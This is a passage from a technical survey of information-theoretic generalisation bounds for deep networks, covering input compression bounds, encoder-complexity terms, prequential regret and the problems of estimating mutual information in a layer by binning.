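These huge numbers could come from a wasteful proof, so Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues constructed a distribution that really is hard to learn. One input has probability 1 − ε, and M rare inputs share the remaining ε equally. The entropy is

H(X) = h(ε) + ε log₂ M,

where h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. Solving for M gives 2^((H(X) − h(ε))/ε). For H(X) = 1 bit and ε = 0.01, h(ε) is 0.081 bits and M is about 2⁹², or 5 × 10²⁷. (The paper prints 2⁹⁴.)

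Suppose a coin toss decides the label of each rare input. A learner can only guess the labels of the rare inputs it has not seen, which leaves an error of about 0.5%. To halve this error, the learner must see half of the rare inputs. Since only one example in a hundred is rare, that takes about 2⁹⁸ examples.

The same distribution is a counterexample to the input compression bound, even with a fixed encoder. Let T be a copy of X, and label the common input "low" and every rare input "high". Consider a decoder that answers "high" only for the rare inputs in its training set. It makes no training errors but mislabels almost every rare input drawn later, so its gap is about 1 percentage point. With a million examples and 1 bit of information about X in T, the bound would limit the gap to 0.17 points.

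Entropy fails here because it is roughly the average number of bits needed to store an input, and a good code can give rare inputs very long descriptions. Each rare input in the example takes almost 99 bits to describe, yet the average is only 1 bit. A guarantee on the error has to cover the rare inputs too.

The example is less alarming than it looks. A learner that always answers "low" is right 99% of the time after seeing a handful of examples, so the difficulty concerns only the last percentage point. The example also doesn't explain much of the number of examples the theorem requires. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues call their bound sharp up to the factor 1/ε², but the 6 in its exponent has no counterpart in the hard case. For 1 bit and ε = 0.1, the hard case has only about 40 rare inputs, whereas the theorem requires 10²⁰ examples. The exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable without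 further assumptions, but the theorem's numbers are far too pessimistic to help in choosing a sample size.

### A bound that is linear in the number of bits

Kawaguchi and colleagues describe the original proof of the input compression bound as incomplete. Their Theorem 1, also for a fixed encoder, seems to do much better than the bound it was meant to rescue. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ G₃ √( (I(X;T|Y) ln 2 + G₂) / n ) + G₁/√n.

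The number of bits now appears directly instead of as an exponent of 2. The theorem also includes only the superfluous information, I(X;T|Y), which can be zero even when the layer keeps everything relevant to the label.

G₁, G₂ and G₃ stay bounded as n grows, apart from logarithmic factors, so for a given distribution and encoder the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The three constants, which the paper sets out in an appendix, explain why this does not contradict the hard case, in which 1 bit of entropy can require 2⁹⁸ examples.

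The proof takes the values of T that are typical for each class, using a definition that works for inputs of fixed size. It then compares how often each value occurs in the sample with its true probability. The chance that at least one of these frequencies is badly off grows in proportion to the number of values. As a result, the bound contains only the logarithm of that number, which is roughly I(X;T|Y). The errors in the individual frequencies still have to be added up, and their sum goes into G₃:

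G₃ = max over labels y of √(2|Y|) × Σ ℓ(t, y) √p(t|y).

The sum runs over the typical values t for class y, and ℓ(t, y) is the decoder's loss on t when the correct label is y. If a class has K equally likely values and the decoder gets them all wrong, the sum is K × √(1/K) = √K. For a deterministic encoder, that equals 2^(I(X;T|Y)/2), so the constant can still grow exponentially with I(X;T|Y).

For example, suppose there are two equally common classes, each with 1,024 equally likely values of T, and no value belongs to both. Then I(X;T|Y) is 10 bits and I(X;T) is 11. Take n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. Someone who knows nothing about the decoder's errors has to allow for a loss of 1 everywhere, so G₃ is 64 and the limit on the gap is 96 points. The input compression bound gives 14 points, and is valid here because the groups are equal in size. If the decoder mislabels 5% of the values in each class,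 G₃ falls to 3.2 and the limit to 4.8 points. But a decoder with a true error of 5% can't have a gap of more than 5 points, so the theorem lowers the limit by only 0.2 points.

G₃ is much smaller when a few values of T carry most of the probability. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that if the probabilities, weighted by the squared loss, fall off exponentially from largest to smallest, then G₃ stays below a constant that does not depend on the number of values. A low I(X;T|Y) does not guarantee that the representation meets this condition. G₂ also depends on the distribution. It measures how much the log-probability of T can change when a hidden factor behind the input, such as the lighting in a photograph, changes.

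For the decoder that memorises rare inputs, G₃ is about 10¹⁴, and Theorem 1 is vacuous until n reaches about 10²⁹. The two results are therefore consistent. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues choose the accuracy first and then look for the worst distribution with a given entropy, which can have as long a tail as the entropy allows. Kawaguchi and colleagues fix the distribution and let n grow, so their constants depend on the length of the tail. The linear dependence applies when the superfluous information varies and the constants stay about the same. It does not imply that 10 superfluous bits require only ten times as many examples as 1 bit, because a representation with more bits usually has more values and so a larger G₃.

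### Tests on infinitely wide networks

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, were the first to compare the input compression bound with measured generalisation gaps. The bound had circulated since a 2017 lecture by Tishby. They used networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer, a mathematical idealisation. Training such a network amounts to kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples. Over all random starting weights, the network's outputs follow a normal distribution with a known formula, so I(X;T) is finite, and Galloway and colleagues could calculate upper and lower estimates of it from the training set alone.

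The experiments used the trained network's final output as T. This output depends on the training labels, so the experiments do not meet the fixed-encoder condition. They test the formula as a rule of thumb outside the setting where it has been proved.

Galloway and colleagues trained networks to tell two classes apart in each of five image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT (satellite images). In one experiment, they varied the depth from one to five layers, the activation function, the strength of regularisation and the number of training examples, from 250 to 2,000. This gave 900 networks per dataset, which they checked at five points during training. In another experiment, they examined up to 4,500 fully trained networks per dataset, covering all 45 pairs of classes. They discarded cases where the upper estimate of I(X;T) exceeded the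 logarithm of n, since the lower estimate can't go that high. This removed some of the networks that compressed least.

With δ = 0.05, a valid bound should hold at least 95% of the time. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the measured gap was below the bound.

| Dataset | During training | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 100 |
| FashionMNIST | 100 | 100 |
| EuroSAT | 93.6 | 95.0 |
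| CIFAR-10 | 59.3 | 68.0 |
| SVHN | 44.5 | 27.0 |

The bound did well on the easy datasets, where the gaps tend to be small. On SVHN it failed for nearly three-quarters of the fully trained networks, far more than the permitted 5%. The success rate rose to 94% for SVHN networks with a test accuracy of at least 80%, and to 96% for CIFAR-10 networks above 87%. But Galloway and colleagues chose these thresholds partly to bring the success rate close to 95%. Applying them also requires a test set, which a generalisation bound is supposed to make unnecessary. Keeping only networks with perfect training accuracy avoids the need for a test set. In the first experiment, the success rate for these networks was 100% on four datasets, including SVHN, which had just 20 cases, but only 72.6% on CIFAR-10.

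Where the bound held, it was sometimes close to the measured gap. For each dataset, Galloway and colleagues took the three most accurate networks and selected the one with the smallest bound. For CIFAR-10 during training, the measured gap was 5.6 points and the bound was 7.6, with fewer than 2,000 examples. For EuroSAT, the bound was 25.6 points, although the network did slightly better on the test set than on the training set. All the selected bounds were well below 50 points, the level at which a bound is uninformative for a two-class task.

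They also trained networks on random labels, which makes generalisation impossible. On one EuroSAT task, a weakly regularised network fitted the true labels and the random labels equally well. Using the lower estimate, its I(X;T) was 5.78 nats with true labels and 6.37 with random labels, and the bound rose from 40.5 to 54.1 points. The bound moved in the right direction, but the measured gap rose much more, from 2.5 points to 50.

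With stronger regularisation, the comparison reversed, and the network that compressed more generalised much worse. The network trained on random labels had an I(X;T) of at most 3.75 nats and a gap of 21.3 points. With true labels, the upper estimate was 5.37 nats and the gap was slightly negative. Galloway and colleagues argue that a fair comparison needs equal training accuracy, because fitting more labels generally takes more information. Here the accuracies were 71% with random labels and 98% with true labels. They also note that nobody should expect the bound to hold exactly when the training labels are random and the test labels are not. Even so, the result shows that I(X;T) alone is a poor guide to the gap when training accuracy varies.

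The bound was only moderately good at ranking networks by their gap. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Among networks with perfect training accuracy, τ between the bound and the gap ranged from 0.19 on CIFAR-10 to 0.39 on FashionMNIST. Among the fully trained networks, training accuracy typically ranked the gaps better than the bound did. Galloway and colleagues point out that a valid upper bound doesn't have to rank networks well, since gaps of 1% and 29% are both consistent with a bound of 30%. But ranking matters if compression is to be used to choose between networks.

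Galloway and colleagues caution against extending their conclusions to ordinary networks. The infinite-width approximation becomes less accurate with more training examples, stronger regularisation and greater depth.

Kawaguchi and colleagues later studied networks of ordinary width, again with encoders learned from the training data. They trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and estimated I(X;T) by adding noise to the activations only for this measurement. They tested for correlations with the gap, not whether the full bound held. The lowest I(X;T) of any layer had a linear correlation of 0.72 with the gap in loss, compared with 0.21 for the average over layers. The average had the higher rank correlation, 0.85 against 0.71. Replacing I(X;T) with I(X;T|Y), one of the two improvements in Theorem 1, changed each of these figures by less than 0.02.

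## Bounds when the network learns its own representation

SGD usually fits every layer to the same training set, so the encoder depends on the examples used to compute the training error. The fixed-encoder bounds do not cover this case, and Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues gave a counterexample showing that no bound based on I(X;T) alone can. Later bounds therefore add a measure of how much the encoder, or the whole network, depends on the training set.

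### An encoder that memorises the labels

Suppose a task has two equally common labels and each input has exactly one correct label. An encoder stores the n training examples and outputs the stored label for each training input. For any other input, it outputs an arbitrary label, such as one chosen in advance by a coin toss for that input. The decoder copies the encoder's output.

T has only two values, so I(X;T) is at most 1 bit. The network makes no errors on its training set, but if that set covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs, the network gets about half of new inputs wrong, no better than guessing. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the input compression bound would limit the gap between training and test error to 1.7 percentage points, while the true gap is about 50. With a million examples, the bound falls to 0.17 points, but the true gap barely changes.

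Counting only the superfluous information, I(X;T|Y), does not help, because it is zero when T is identical to Y, as it is on the training set. The encoder is even a minimal sufficient statistic for the training sample, because it keeps everything about the labels in a single bit. On the information bottleneck objective computed from the sample, it scores the same as an encoder that has learned the true rule.

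The fixed-encoder proof fails at the counting step when the network also learns the encoder. A fixed two-valued encoder allows only four decoders, so the bound has to cover only four candidates. A learner that also chooses the encoder can produce any of the 2ⁿ labellings of the n training inputs. Putting M = 2ⁿ into the bound for a finite list of candidates gives an allowance of about 59 points, however large n is. With the correct count, the bound therefore does not rule out the 50-point gap.

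A limit on I(X;T) restricts how finely the encoder divides the inputs, but not which inputs it groups together. As with the earlier bounds, the sample is then no guide to unseen inputs, by the "no free lunch" theorem. Low I(X;T) is therefore not sufficient for generalisation when the network learns its encoder. The example doesn't show that SGD would find an encoder that generalises badly, but a guarantee based on I(X;T) would have to hold for such an encoder, and it does not.

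Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest learning the encoder without labels, since an encoder that never sees the labels cannot memorise them. Requiring the encoder to be smooth is not enough to prevent memorisation. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) describes an encoder with an arbitrarily narrow, smooth bump around each training input. This encoder still reproduces the training labels, and its error on new data stays at 50%. Ruling this out requires limiting either how steep the encoder can be or how much the training set can influence the whole predictor. The paper adds that the second limit must cover every way the data affect the result, such as choosing which saved version of the network to keep.

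### Limiting what the weights reveal about the training set

An older family of bounds measures this influence directly as I(S;W), the information that the trained weights W carry about the training set S, without using the hidden layers. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap, averaged over all the training sets a learner might draw, is at most √(I(S;W)/(2n)), with the information in nats. An algorithm that ignores its data has I(S;W) = 0, so its average gap is zero.

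The memorising encoder has a very large I(S;W). Suppose the inputs are black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, all equally likely, and the encoder outputs "high" only for training images with that label. Anyone who inspects the encoder can then recover about 5,000 of the 10,000 training images, or about 3.9 million bits. The bound is therefore vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing about new inputs.

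PAC-Bayes bounds depend on a related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions over networks. The user picks the first, the *prior*, before seeing the data, and training produces the second, the *posterior*. The divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior. It is also the net number of bits needed to describe a network drawn from the posterior with a code designed for the prior.

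Both types of bound are hard to apply to large networks. Yang and colleagues point out that I(S;W) can be infinite when training is deterministic, and that estimating it involves objects with millions of dimensions. PAC-Bayes needs a prior that reflects the complicated dependencies among the weights. Another version of the information bound uses 2n examples, half of them randomly assigned to training, and measures how much the weights reveal about the assignment. This keeps the information finite, but it requires a second sample as large as the training set.

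### A bound with two kinds of information

Kawaguchi and colleagues combined the two approaches in their Theorem 2, which keeps the superfluous information from the fixed-encoder bound and adds the encoder-complexity term, I(φ;S). With probability at least 1 − δ, every hidden layer satisfies

gap ≤ G₃ √( ((I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) ln 2 + G₂′) / n ) + G₁′/√n.

The theorem also gives a bound for the output layer, where the encoder is the entire network. That bound contains I(φ;S) but not I(X;T|Y), and is essentially the older weight-based bound. One can use the bound from whichever layer gives the smallest value.

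The two information terms involve different sources of randomness. I(X;T|Y) measures how much the output of one trained encoder reveals about a randomly drawn input, while I(φ;S) measures how much the training procedure would change the encoder if the training set were different. If the encoder is trained entirely on other data, I(φ;S) is zero and the bound reduces to the fixed-encoder case. If it is pretrained on other data and then adapted to S, I(φ;S) falls between zero and its value for training on S from scratch, which is one possible explanation for the benefit of transfer learning.

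The proof extends the finite-list argument from individual networks to encoders:

1. Different training sets lead to different encoders, but some are much more likely than others. Kawaguchi and colleagues collect enough likely encoders to include the trained one with probability at least 1 − δ. The set has at most 2^(I(φ;S) + C) members, where C is a further constant.
2. Each encoder in the set is fixed in advance, because the set depends on the training procedure and the data distribution but not on the sample actually drawn. The fixed-encoder theorem therefore applies to each of them.
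3. For the theorem to hold for all of them at once, each must have a failure probability of at most δ/2^(I(φ;S) + C). This adds (I(φ;S) + C) ln 2 to the logarithm of 1/δ that was already under the square root.
4. The trained encoder is almost certainly in the set, so the bound almost certainly holds for it.

For example, with 10 bits of encoder information and C = 0, there are 1,024 likely encoders, and covering them all adds about 6.9 to the numerator.

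The constant C can be large. It includes H(φ|S), the uncertainty about the encoder that remains when the training set is known, which comes from random starting weights and random batches. Adding H(φ|S) to I(φ;S) gives H(φ), the full entropy of the encoder. Random noise in training can lower I(φ;S), and so improve a bound based on I(S;W), but it cannot lower this sum. C also grows if the distribution of trained encoders has a long tail, for the same reason that rare inputs were a problem in the fixed-encoder case. The constant G₃ also carries over to this theorem, and it can grow exponentially with the superfluous information.

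Theorem 2 also does not make compression necessary, because its bound for the output layer does not involve I(X;T|Y). A network that depends little on its particular training set has a small generalisation gap even if its hidden layers retain the whole input. This is consistent with Kawaguchi and colleagues' remark that the information bottleneck is not the only way to control the gap.

### The trade-off with depth

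At the input, the encoder copies X, so I(φ;S) is zero and the superfluous information is as large as it can be. Each further layer can discard some of that information, but it also adds trained weights to the encoder, which can only raise I(φ;S). The layer that gives the tightest bound depends on how quickly the superfluous information falls and I(φ;S) rises.

Kawaguchi and colleagues estimated both terms for networks trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the estimates, in thousands, for the network with the lowest test loss.

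| Layer | I(X;T\|Y) | I(φ;S) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 57.8 | 0 | 57.8 |
| First convolution | 17.8 | 3.7 | 21.5 |
| After block 1 | 15.4 | 949 | 964 |
| After block 2 | 7.7 | 2,125 | 2,132 |
| After block 3 | 5.3 | 5,824 | 5,830 |

The sum is smallest right after the first layer of weights. The last hidden layer compresses the input most, but its sum is about 270 times larger because of the encoder term. If these estimates were right, the theorem would give little reason to want strong compression in late layers.

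However, the figures are not credible as amounts of information. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains at most 24,576 bits, less than half of the estimate for the input. The encoder estimates come from five training sets, and knowing which of the five a network used gives at most 2.3 bits. Kawaguchi and colleagues used estimators that give upper limits, and here the limits are far too high. The estimates can still be used to rank networks, but not to calculate the bound. With these estimates, the square root would be around 1 before multiplying by G₃, so the bound would probably be vacuous.

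I(φ;S) is the harder term to estimate because a developer normally has only one training set and one trained encoder. Kawaguchi and colleagues retrained their networks on several samples and approximated the weights from each sample with a normal distribution. For language models, *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) avoids retraining by replacing the encoder term with an upper bound that depends on how far the weights moved from their starting values. A developer can calculate that distance, but weights can move a long way without storing much information about particular examples.

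### Whether the combined measure predicts the gap

Kawaguchi and colleagues tested whether adding the encoder term improves predictions of the gap. One test used a toy problem of sorting points in a plane into five classes, with only 50 training points. The networks added noise to T, and training held the estimated I(X;T) at about half its usual value, so that differences in compression could not explain much of the variation in the gap. The team trained 216 networks that differed in width, training set and amount of weight decay, and discarded 36 that fitted the training data poorly.

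A second estimate of I(X;T), which still varied from one network to another, had a linear correlation of 0.37 with the gap in loss. The combined measure reached 0.41 after Kawaguchi and colleagues rescaled the encoder term so that both terms had the same average. Without rescaling, the encoder term was so much larger that the correlation was 0.02, the same as for the encoder term alone. The theorem adds the two terms in the same units and does not justify rescaling them.

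The figures above were estimated from 500 points generated for the purpose, which a learner would not normally have. When the estimates used only the 50 training points, the rescaled sum had a clearer advantage, with a correlation of 0.29 compared with 0.04 for I(X;T|Y).

On 144 networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the sum with the same rescaling also had a higher correlation than I(X;T) alone (0.64 against 0.55 on MNIST, and 0.65 against 0.51 on FashionMNIST). Without rescaling, the sum's correlation was higher still on MNIST (0.76) but much lower on FashionMNIST (0.33), so a user would not know in advance whether to rescale.

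Another toy experiment raises a more serious problem for using I(X;T) as a training penalty. In networks trained normally, I(X;T), estimated by binning, had a correlation of 0.30 with the generalisation gap. When training explicitly penalised information about the input, the correlation was −0.04, and adding the encoder term raised it only to about 0.08. Networks can evidently lower the measured information in ways largely unrelated to the gap, as the memorising encoder would suggest.

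The largest test used the 540 CIFAR-10 networks from the previous section. The table shows correlations with the gap in loss. The linear correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and the rank correlation depends only on the order of the networks.

| Measure | Linear | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| I(X;T\|Y), lowest layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| I(φ;S), whole network | 0.29 | 0.54 |
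| I(X;T\|Y) + I(φ;S), lowest layer | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Training loss | −0.84 | −0.81 |

Adding the encoder term to the superfluous information raised the linear correlation from 0.71 to 0.85. But in rank correlation, the average of I(X;T) alone reached 0.848, compared with 0.863 for the combined quantity. The gain also depends on how much noise the estimator adds to the activations. With another common noise setting, the lowest I(X;T) alone had a linear correlation of 0.85, and the best combined measure had 0.84.

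The last row of the table shows training loss, which is not an information-theoretic measure. Networks that fitted their training data more closely had larger gaps, so training loss predicted the gap almost as well as the combined measure did. For the gap in classification error, training error was the better predictor, with a correlation of −0.88 against 0.76 for the combined measure. Much of what the information measures capture may therefore be how closely each network fitted its training data. These are also correlations across networks that differ in several ways, so they cannot show that compression reduces the gap.

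### From encoder complexity to description length

A long description of the encoder and a strong dependence on the training set are different things, but one limits the other. Yang and colleagues start from the information that is usually measured in practice, between all n training inputs, Xⁿ, and their representations, Tⁿ. Using the chain rule for mutual information, they prove that

I(Xⁿ;Tⁿ) ≤ I(Xⁿ;Tⁿ|φ) + I(Xⁿ;φ).

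The term I(Xⁿ;Tⁿ|φ) is the fixed-encoder information, averaged over the encoders that training might produce. The term I(Xⁿ;φ) measures how much the encoder depends on the training inputs, and is zero if training always returns the same encoder.

The memorising encoder from the earlier image example shows why it matters to separate I(Xⁿ;Tⁿ) from I(Xⁿ;φ). On 10,000 training images with balanced labels, it outputs the correct label every time, and so does a fixed encoder that applies the true rule. I(Xⁿ;Tⁿ) is therefore 10,000 bits for both, and a penalty on it would not distinguish them. But I(Xⁿ;φ) is zero for the fixed encoder and about 3.9 million bits for the memorising encoder.

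The encoder term is at most the entropy of the encoder, which is at most the entropy of its weights, which in turn is at most the average number of bits any code needs to write those weights down:

I(Xⁿ;φ) ≤ I(φ;S) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(weights) ≤ average description length.

If training reliably produces weights with a short description, Kawaguchi and colleagues' encoder term must be small, which gives weight compression a role in a bound on learned representations. But a small encoder term does not imply that the weights have a short description. A large encoder trained on other data and then frozen may take millions of bits to write out in a standard format, yet it carries no information about S.

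### Measuring description length through training

Writing out millions of weights efficiently is hard, so Yang and colleagues propose an indirect measure, the *prequential regret*. Imagine that a sender has the labels of the training set and a receiver has only the inputs. Both have the same untrained network and the same training recipe. The sender transmits the labels in blocks:

1. For the opening block the code treats all labels as equally likely, which costs log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits per label for ten classes.
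2. Both sides train the network on the labels sent so far.
3. The network predicts the next block, and the sender uses a code based on its predictions. A correct label that the network gave a probability of 50% costs 1 bit, and one that it gave 90% costs 0.15 bits.
4. They repeat the training and coding until the receiver has all the labels.

The regret is the total code length minus the number of bits the final network would need to encode the same labels. Suppose four blocks of 100 labels take 332, 150, 80 and 40 bits, 602 in all, and the final network could encode all 400 labels in 10 bits. The regret is then 592 bits, or about 1.5 bits per label. At the end, the receiver can obtain the final network by running the training recipe, without having been sent any weights. Intuitively, the extra 592 bits must have conveyed the information that specifies the network.

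Yang and colleagues formalise the intuition by proving that, under a condition on the fit, the expected regret is at least I(Y;W|X), the number of bits the trained weights carry about the training labels when the inputs are known. They interpret this quantity as a description length for the weights, under a code suited to the networks the algorithm tends to produce.

The condition requires the trained network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as would an observer who knows how the algorithm works and has seen the inputs and the trained weights. Yang and colleagues say that the condition fails when a network underfits, and also when it memorises so strongly that the weights almost identify the labels. They have no direct way to check the condition in a real network.

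The theorem is also useful only when labels are partly random, whereas in standard image datasets the inputs almost determine the labels. If each input has one correct label, the observer already knows all the labels from the inputs, so the weights can't add information about them and I(Y;W|X) is zero. The network would have to give those labels a probability of exactly 1, which the usual output function never does.

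Yang and colleagues then derive a bound on the error rate over a finite test set. Their proof requires a description of which examples in the combined pool were used for training, and this description is so long that the theorem always permits a test error of 100%, however small the regret is. Suppose a pool has four examples, two for training and two for testing, and a classifier is right on the training pair and wrong on the test pair. There are six ways to choose the training pair, so a random choice would give this result one time in six. The theorem excludes only results with a probability below δ/12, so it allows this one. The same calculation works for any pool and any training error, and the version of the theorem for randomised training has the same defect.

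The evidence for the regret is its correlation with the gap. Yang and colleagues trained networks with the same 540 combinations of settings on CIFAR-10 and divided the training data into up to 40 blocks of increasing size. The regret had a linear correlation of 0.92 and a rank correlation of 0.88 with the gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in error. On CIFAR-100, the linear correlations across 99 networks were also above 0.9. Three of these networks, all badly underfitted with training accuracy below 25%, had a negative regret, which cannot be a description length.

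The comparison with the earlier 0.85 is not quite fair, because Yang and colleagues left out CIFAR-10 networks with training accuracy below 85%, while Kawaguchi and colleagues included networks with accuracies as low as 54%. The two groups also used different learning rates.

The main reason for caution is that we would expect a high correlation between the regret and the generalisation gap even if description length had nothing to do with generalisation. Each block is new to the network that predicts it, so its code length is a test loss. The regret adds up these test losses during training and subtracts the final network's training loss, which is very close to the definition of the gap. The last block alone holds about an eighth of the data and tests a network trained on the other seven-eighths.

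The regret is still a practical diagnostic. It needs no estimate of mutual information, and the final network can train on every labelled example. It does require repeated training, up to 40 rounds per network, although each round starts from the previous round's weights. On CIFAR-100, Kawaguchi and colleagues' estimates did not finish within the 48 hours that Yang and colleagues allowed.

### Comparing a layer's activity on training and new data

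A network generalises if its last layers respond to new inputs as they do to training inputs. He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, build a bound from this idea. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average gap over training sets satisfies, at every layer,

average gap ≤ average over training examples i of √( (Aᵢ + Bᵢ)/2 ).

Aᵢ is the information that the later layers' weights carry about the layer's activity on example i and that example's label, given the earlier layers' weights. Bᵢ is the KL divergence between two joint distributions of activity and label, one for training example i and one for a new example.

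This bound detects the memorising encoder. T always agrees with the label on training inputs but only half the time on new inputs, where the encoder outputs coin tosses. The KL divergence between the two cases is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and Aᵢ is zero because the decoder has nothing to learn. The bound is 59 points, and the true gap is 50. I(X;T) does not reflect the difference between training and new inputs because it depends only on how T relates to the input.

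At the input, the bound reduces to a weight-based bound of the I(S;W) type, applied to one example at a time. It then shrinks or stays the same at each deeper layer, because processing two distributions in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart (a relative of the data processing inequality). If every layer is one-to-one, all the layers give the same value. A layer that merges inputs can improve the bound, so discarding information may help even when the encoder is learned. But this result compares layers within one network, and does not imply that adding layers lowers a network's generalisation gap.

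Deeper layers may barely improve the bound. He and colleagues worked out a formula for a simple case, with two classes that form overlapping normal distributions and a network that is linear up to its output. With 100 input dimensions and 1,000 examples, the formula gives 0.6326 at the input and 0.6325 at the last layer, even though the last layer has reduced the 100 dimensions to one. The difference is small because almost all of the bound comes from a term that is the same at every layer.

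He and colleagues also prove a version with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the activity on training data would have to move to match the activity on new data. Unlike KL divergence, this distance stays finite when the two sets of activity do not overlap, and it takes account of how close together activations are. The distance need not shrink with depth, and He and colleagues call the layer where it is smallest the generalisation funnel. In a ten-layer example, they could place the funnel at layer 3, 5 or 7 by changing how they generated the weights. The best layer therefore need not be the last, but they generated these weights with a method designed for the purpose, not with SGD.

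An ordinary deterministic layer is not guaranteed in general to make the KL-based bound strictly smaller, but adding noise can guarantee this. With dropout, which switches off each neuron at random with probability p, He and colleagues show that a layer of d neurons multiplies the input-related part of the bound by 1 − pᵈ. With p = 0.5, ten layers of two neurons each reduce that part to about 6%, while ten layers of ten neurons each leave 99% of it. With 100 neurons per layer, the reduction is too small to matter, and practical networks are usually wider than that. He and colleagues find that deeper and narrower networks generalised better in their examples, but they leave open how widely this holds.

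Applying any of these bounds to a trained network would require quantities that one training run does not supply. Bᵢ compares the layer's activity on training data with its activity on new data, in a space that may have thousands of dimensions, and estimating the activity on new data takes fresh examples. In the dropout version, the remaining unknown is the information the weights carry about each training input given its label, which He and colleagues describe as hard to determine because it depends on both the data and the learning algorithm.

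## How information in a layer is measured

Every bound based on input compression, and every test of whether networks compress, requires a value for I(X;T) or I(X;T|Y). An ordinary trained network is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same activity, so the exact value of I(X;T) is usually either infinite or a constant that does not depend on the weights. Researchers therefore measure a substitute, and different substitutes can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same network compresses.

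### Why the exact value is uninformative

Suppose a single neuron computes T = tanh(wX), where tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Unless w is zero, each input gives a different T, so T determines X exactly. If X is continuous, specifying it exactly takes infinitely many bits, and T contains all of them. Each further decimal place of T adds about 3.3 bits of information about X, without limit.

In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018), Amjad and Geiger proved that if the input distribution has a continuous part, I(X;T), the mutual information between the input and a layer's activity, is infinite at every hidden layer for almost every choice of weights. The theorem covers networks that use tanh, the sigmoid or leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. Even a layer of three neurons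 fed by 784 pixels can hold infinitely many bits in the fine decimal places of its activity.

For a finite dataset, I(X;T) is at most H(X), which is log₂ n bits if the n inputs are different and equally likely. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that strictly increasing activation functions keep different inputs distinct for all but a negligible set of weights. I(X;T) then stays at this maximum, because two activations count as different however close together they are. For the 4,096 patterns in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment, it is 12 bits before, during and after training.

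An untrained network therefore retains as much as a trained one. *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis* (2026) reports estimates of a related quantity, where 1 means the features are independent of the input. The estimate was about 1,500 for a network with random weights. Adding noise to the features brought it close to 1.

ReLU networks can be an exception, because ReLU gives all negative values the same output. Kawaguchi and colleagues proved that, for any given ReLU network, I(X;T|Y) is finite for infinitely many continuous input distributions. A small network from Amjad and Geiger's paper shows how this can happen. It computes

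T = ReLU(X − a) − ReLU(X − a − b),

which is 0 for inputs below a, rises steadily between a and a + b, and stays at b from there on. Suppose that half the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and the other half between 0.8 and 1. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, the whole slope falls in the empty gap, so T has two values and I(X;T) is 1 bit. With a = 0.1, some inputs land on the slope and I(X;T) is infinite.

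Computers store numbers with finite precision, so infinite information never arises in practice. Kawaguchi and colleagues rely on this to keep their main theorems finite. But finite precision alone does not make the resulting value informative, because a standard 32-bit number has up to 2³² possible values. When Saxe, Bansal and colleagues rounded activations only to machine precision in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), the measured information stayed at 12 bits in most layers.

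### A model with three neurons

Information in a layer is usually estimated by binning, which divides each neuron's range into intervals and records only which interval the activity falls in. Saxe and colleagues used a minimal network to show how binning can produce apparent compression. The input X follows a standard normal distribution, and a single weight w connects it to one hidden neuron with activity f(wX). When f is tanh, 30 equal bins cover the range from −1 to 1.

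Let T be the bin that contains f(wX). T is a function of X, so I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of landing in bin i, which has edges bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁. If f is increasing and the weight w is positive, pᵢ is the probability that X lies between f⁻¹(bᵢ)/w and f⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w. The normal distribution gives the exact values below, in bits. The ReLU column uses bins of the same width, extending upwards without limit.

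| Weight w | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

With a tiny weight, the tanh neuron's activity stays so close to zero that the bins record only its sign, which is 1 bit. At w = 1 the activity is spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, close to the maximum of log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits. Larger weights push the neuron into saturation, where its output is nearly −1 or 1 for most inputs. At w = 100, about 99% of inputs fall in the two outermost bins, and the measured information drops back towards 1 bit.

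ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights spread the positive activations over more bins. Half the inputs are negative and share the zero bin, so each doubling of a large weight adds only about half a bit to the measured information.

The exact I(X;T) is infinite in every row, for both functions. Training usually starts with small weights and increases them, which is necessary for a tanh network to compute a function that is far from linear. A tanh neuron therefore tends to move down the table during training, and its binned information can rise and then fall even though the neuron loses no information.

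The fall in measured information also depends on where the bin edges are. Saxe and colleagues spaced the edges evenly over the neuron's input, before tanh is applied, which makes the bins for its output much narrower near −1 and 1. In the three-neuron model, the measured information then kept rising with the weight. In a tanh network of the kind Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had studied, compression disappeared from most layers.

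### Binning as added noise

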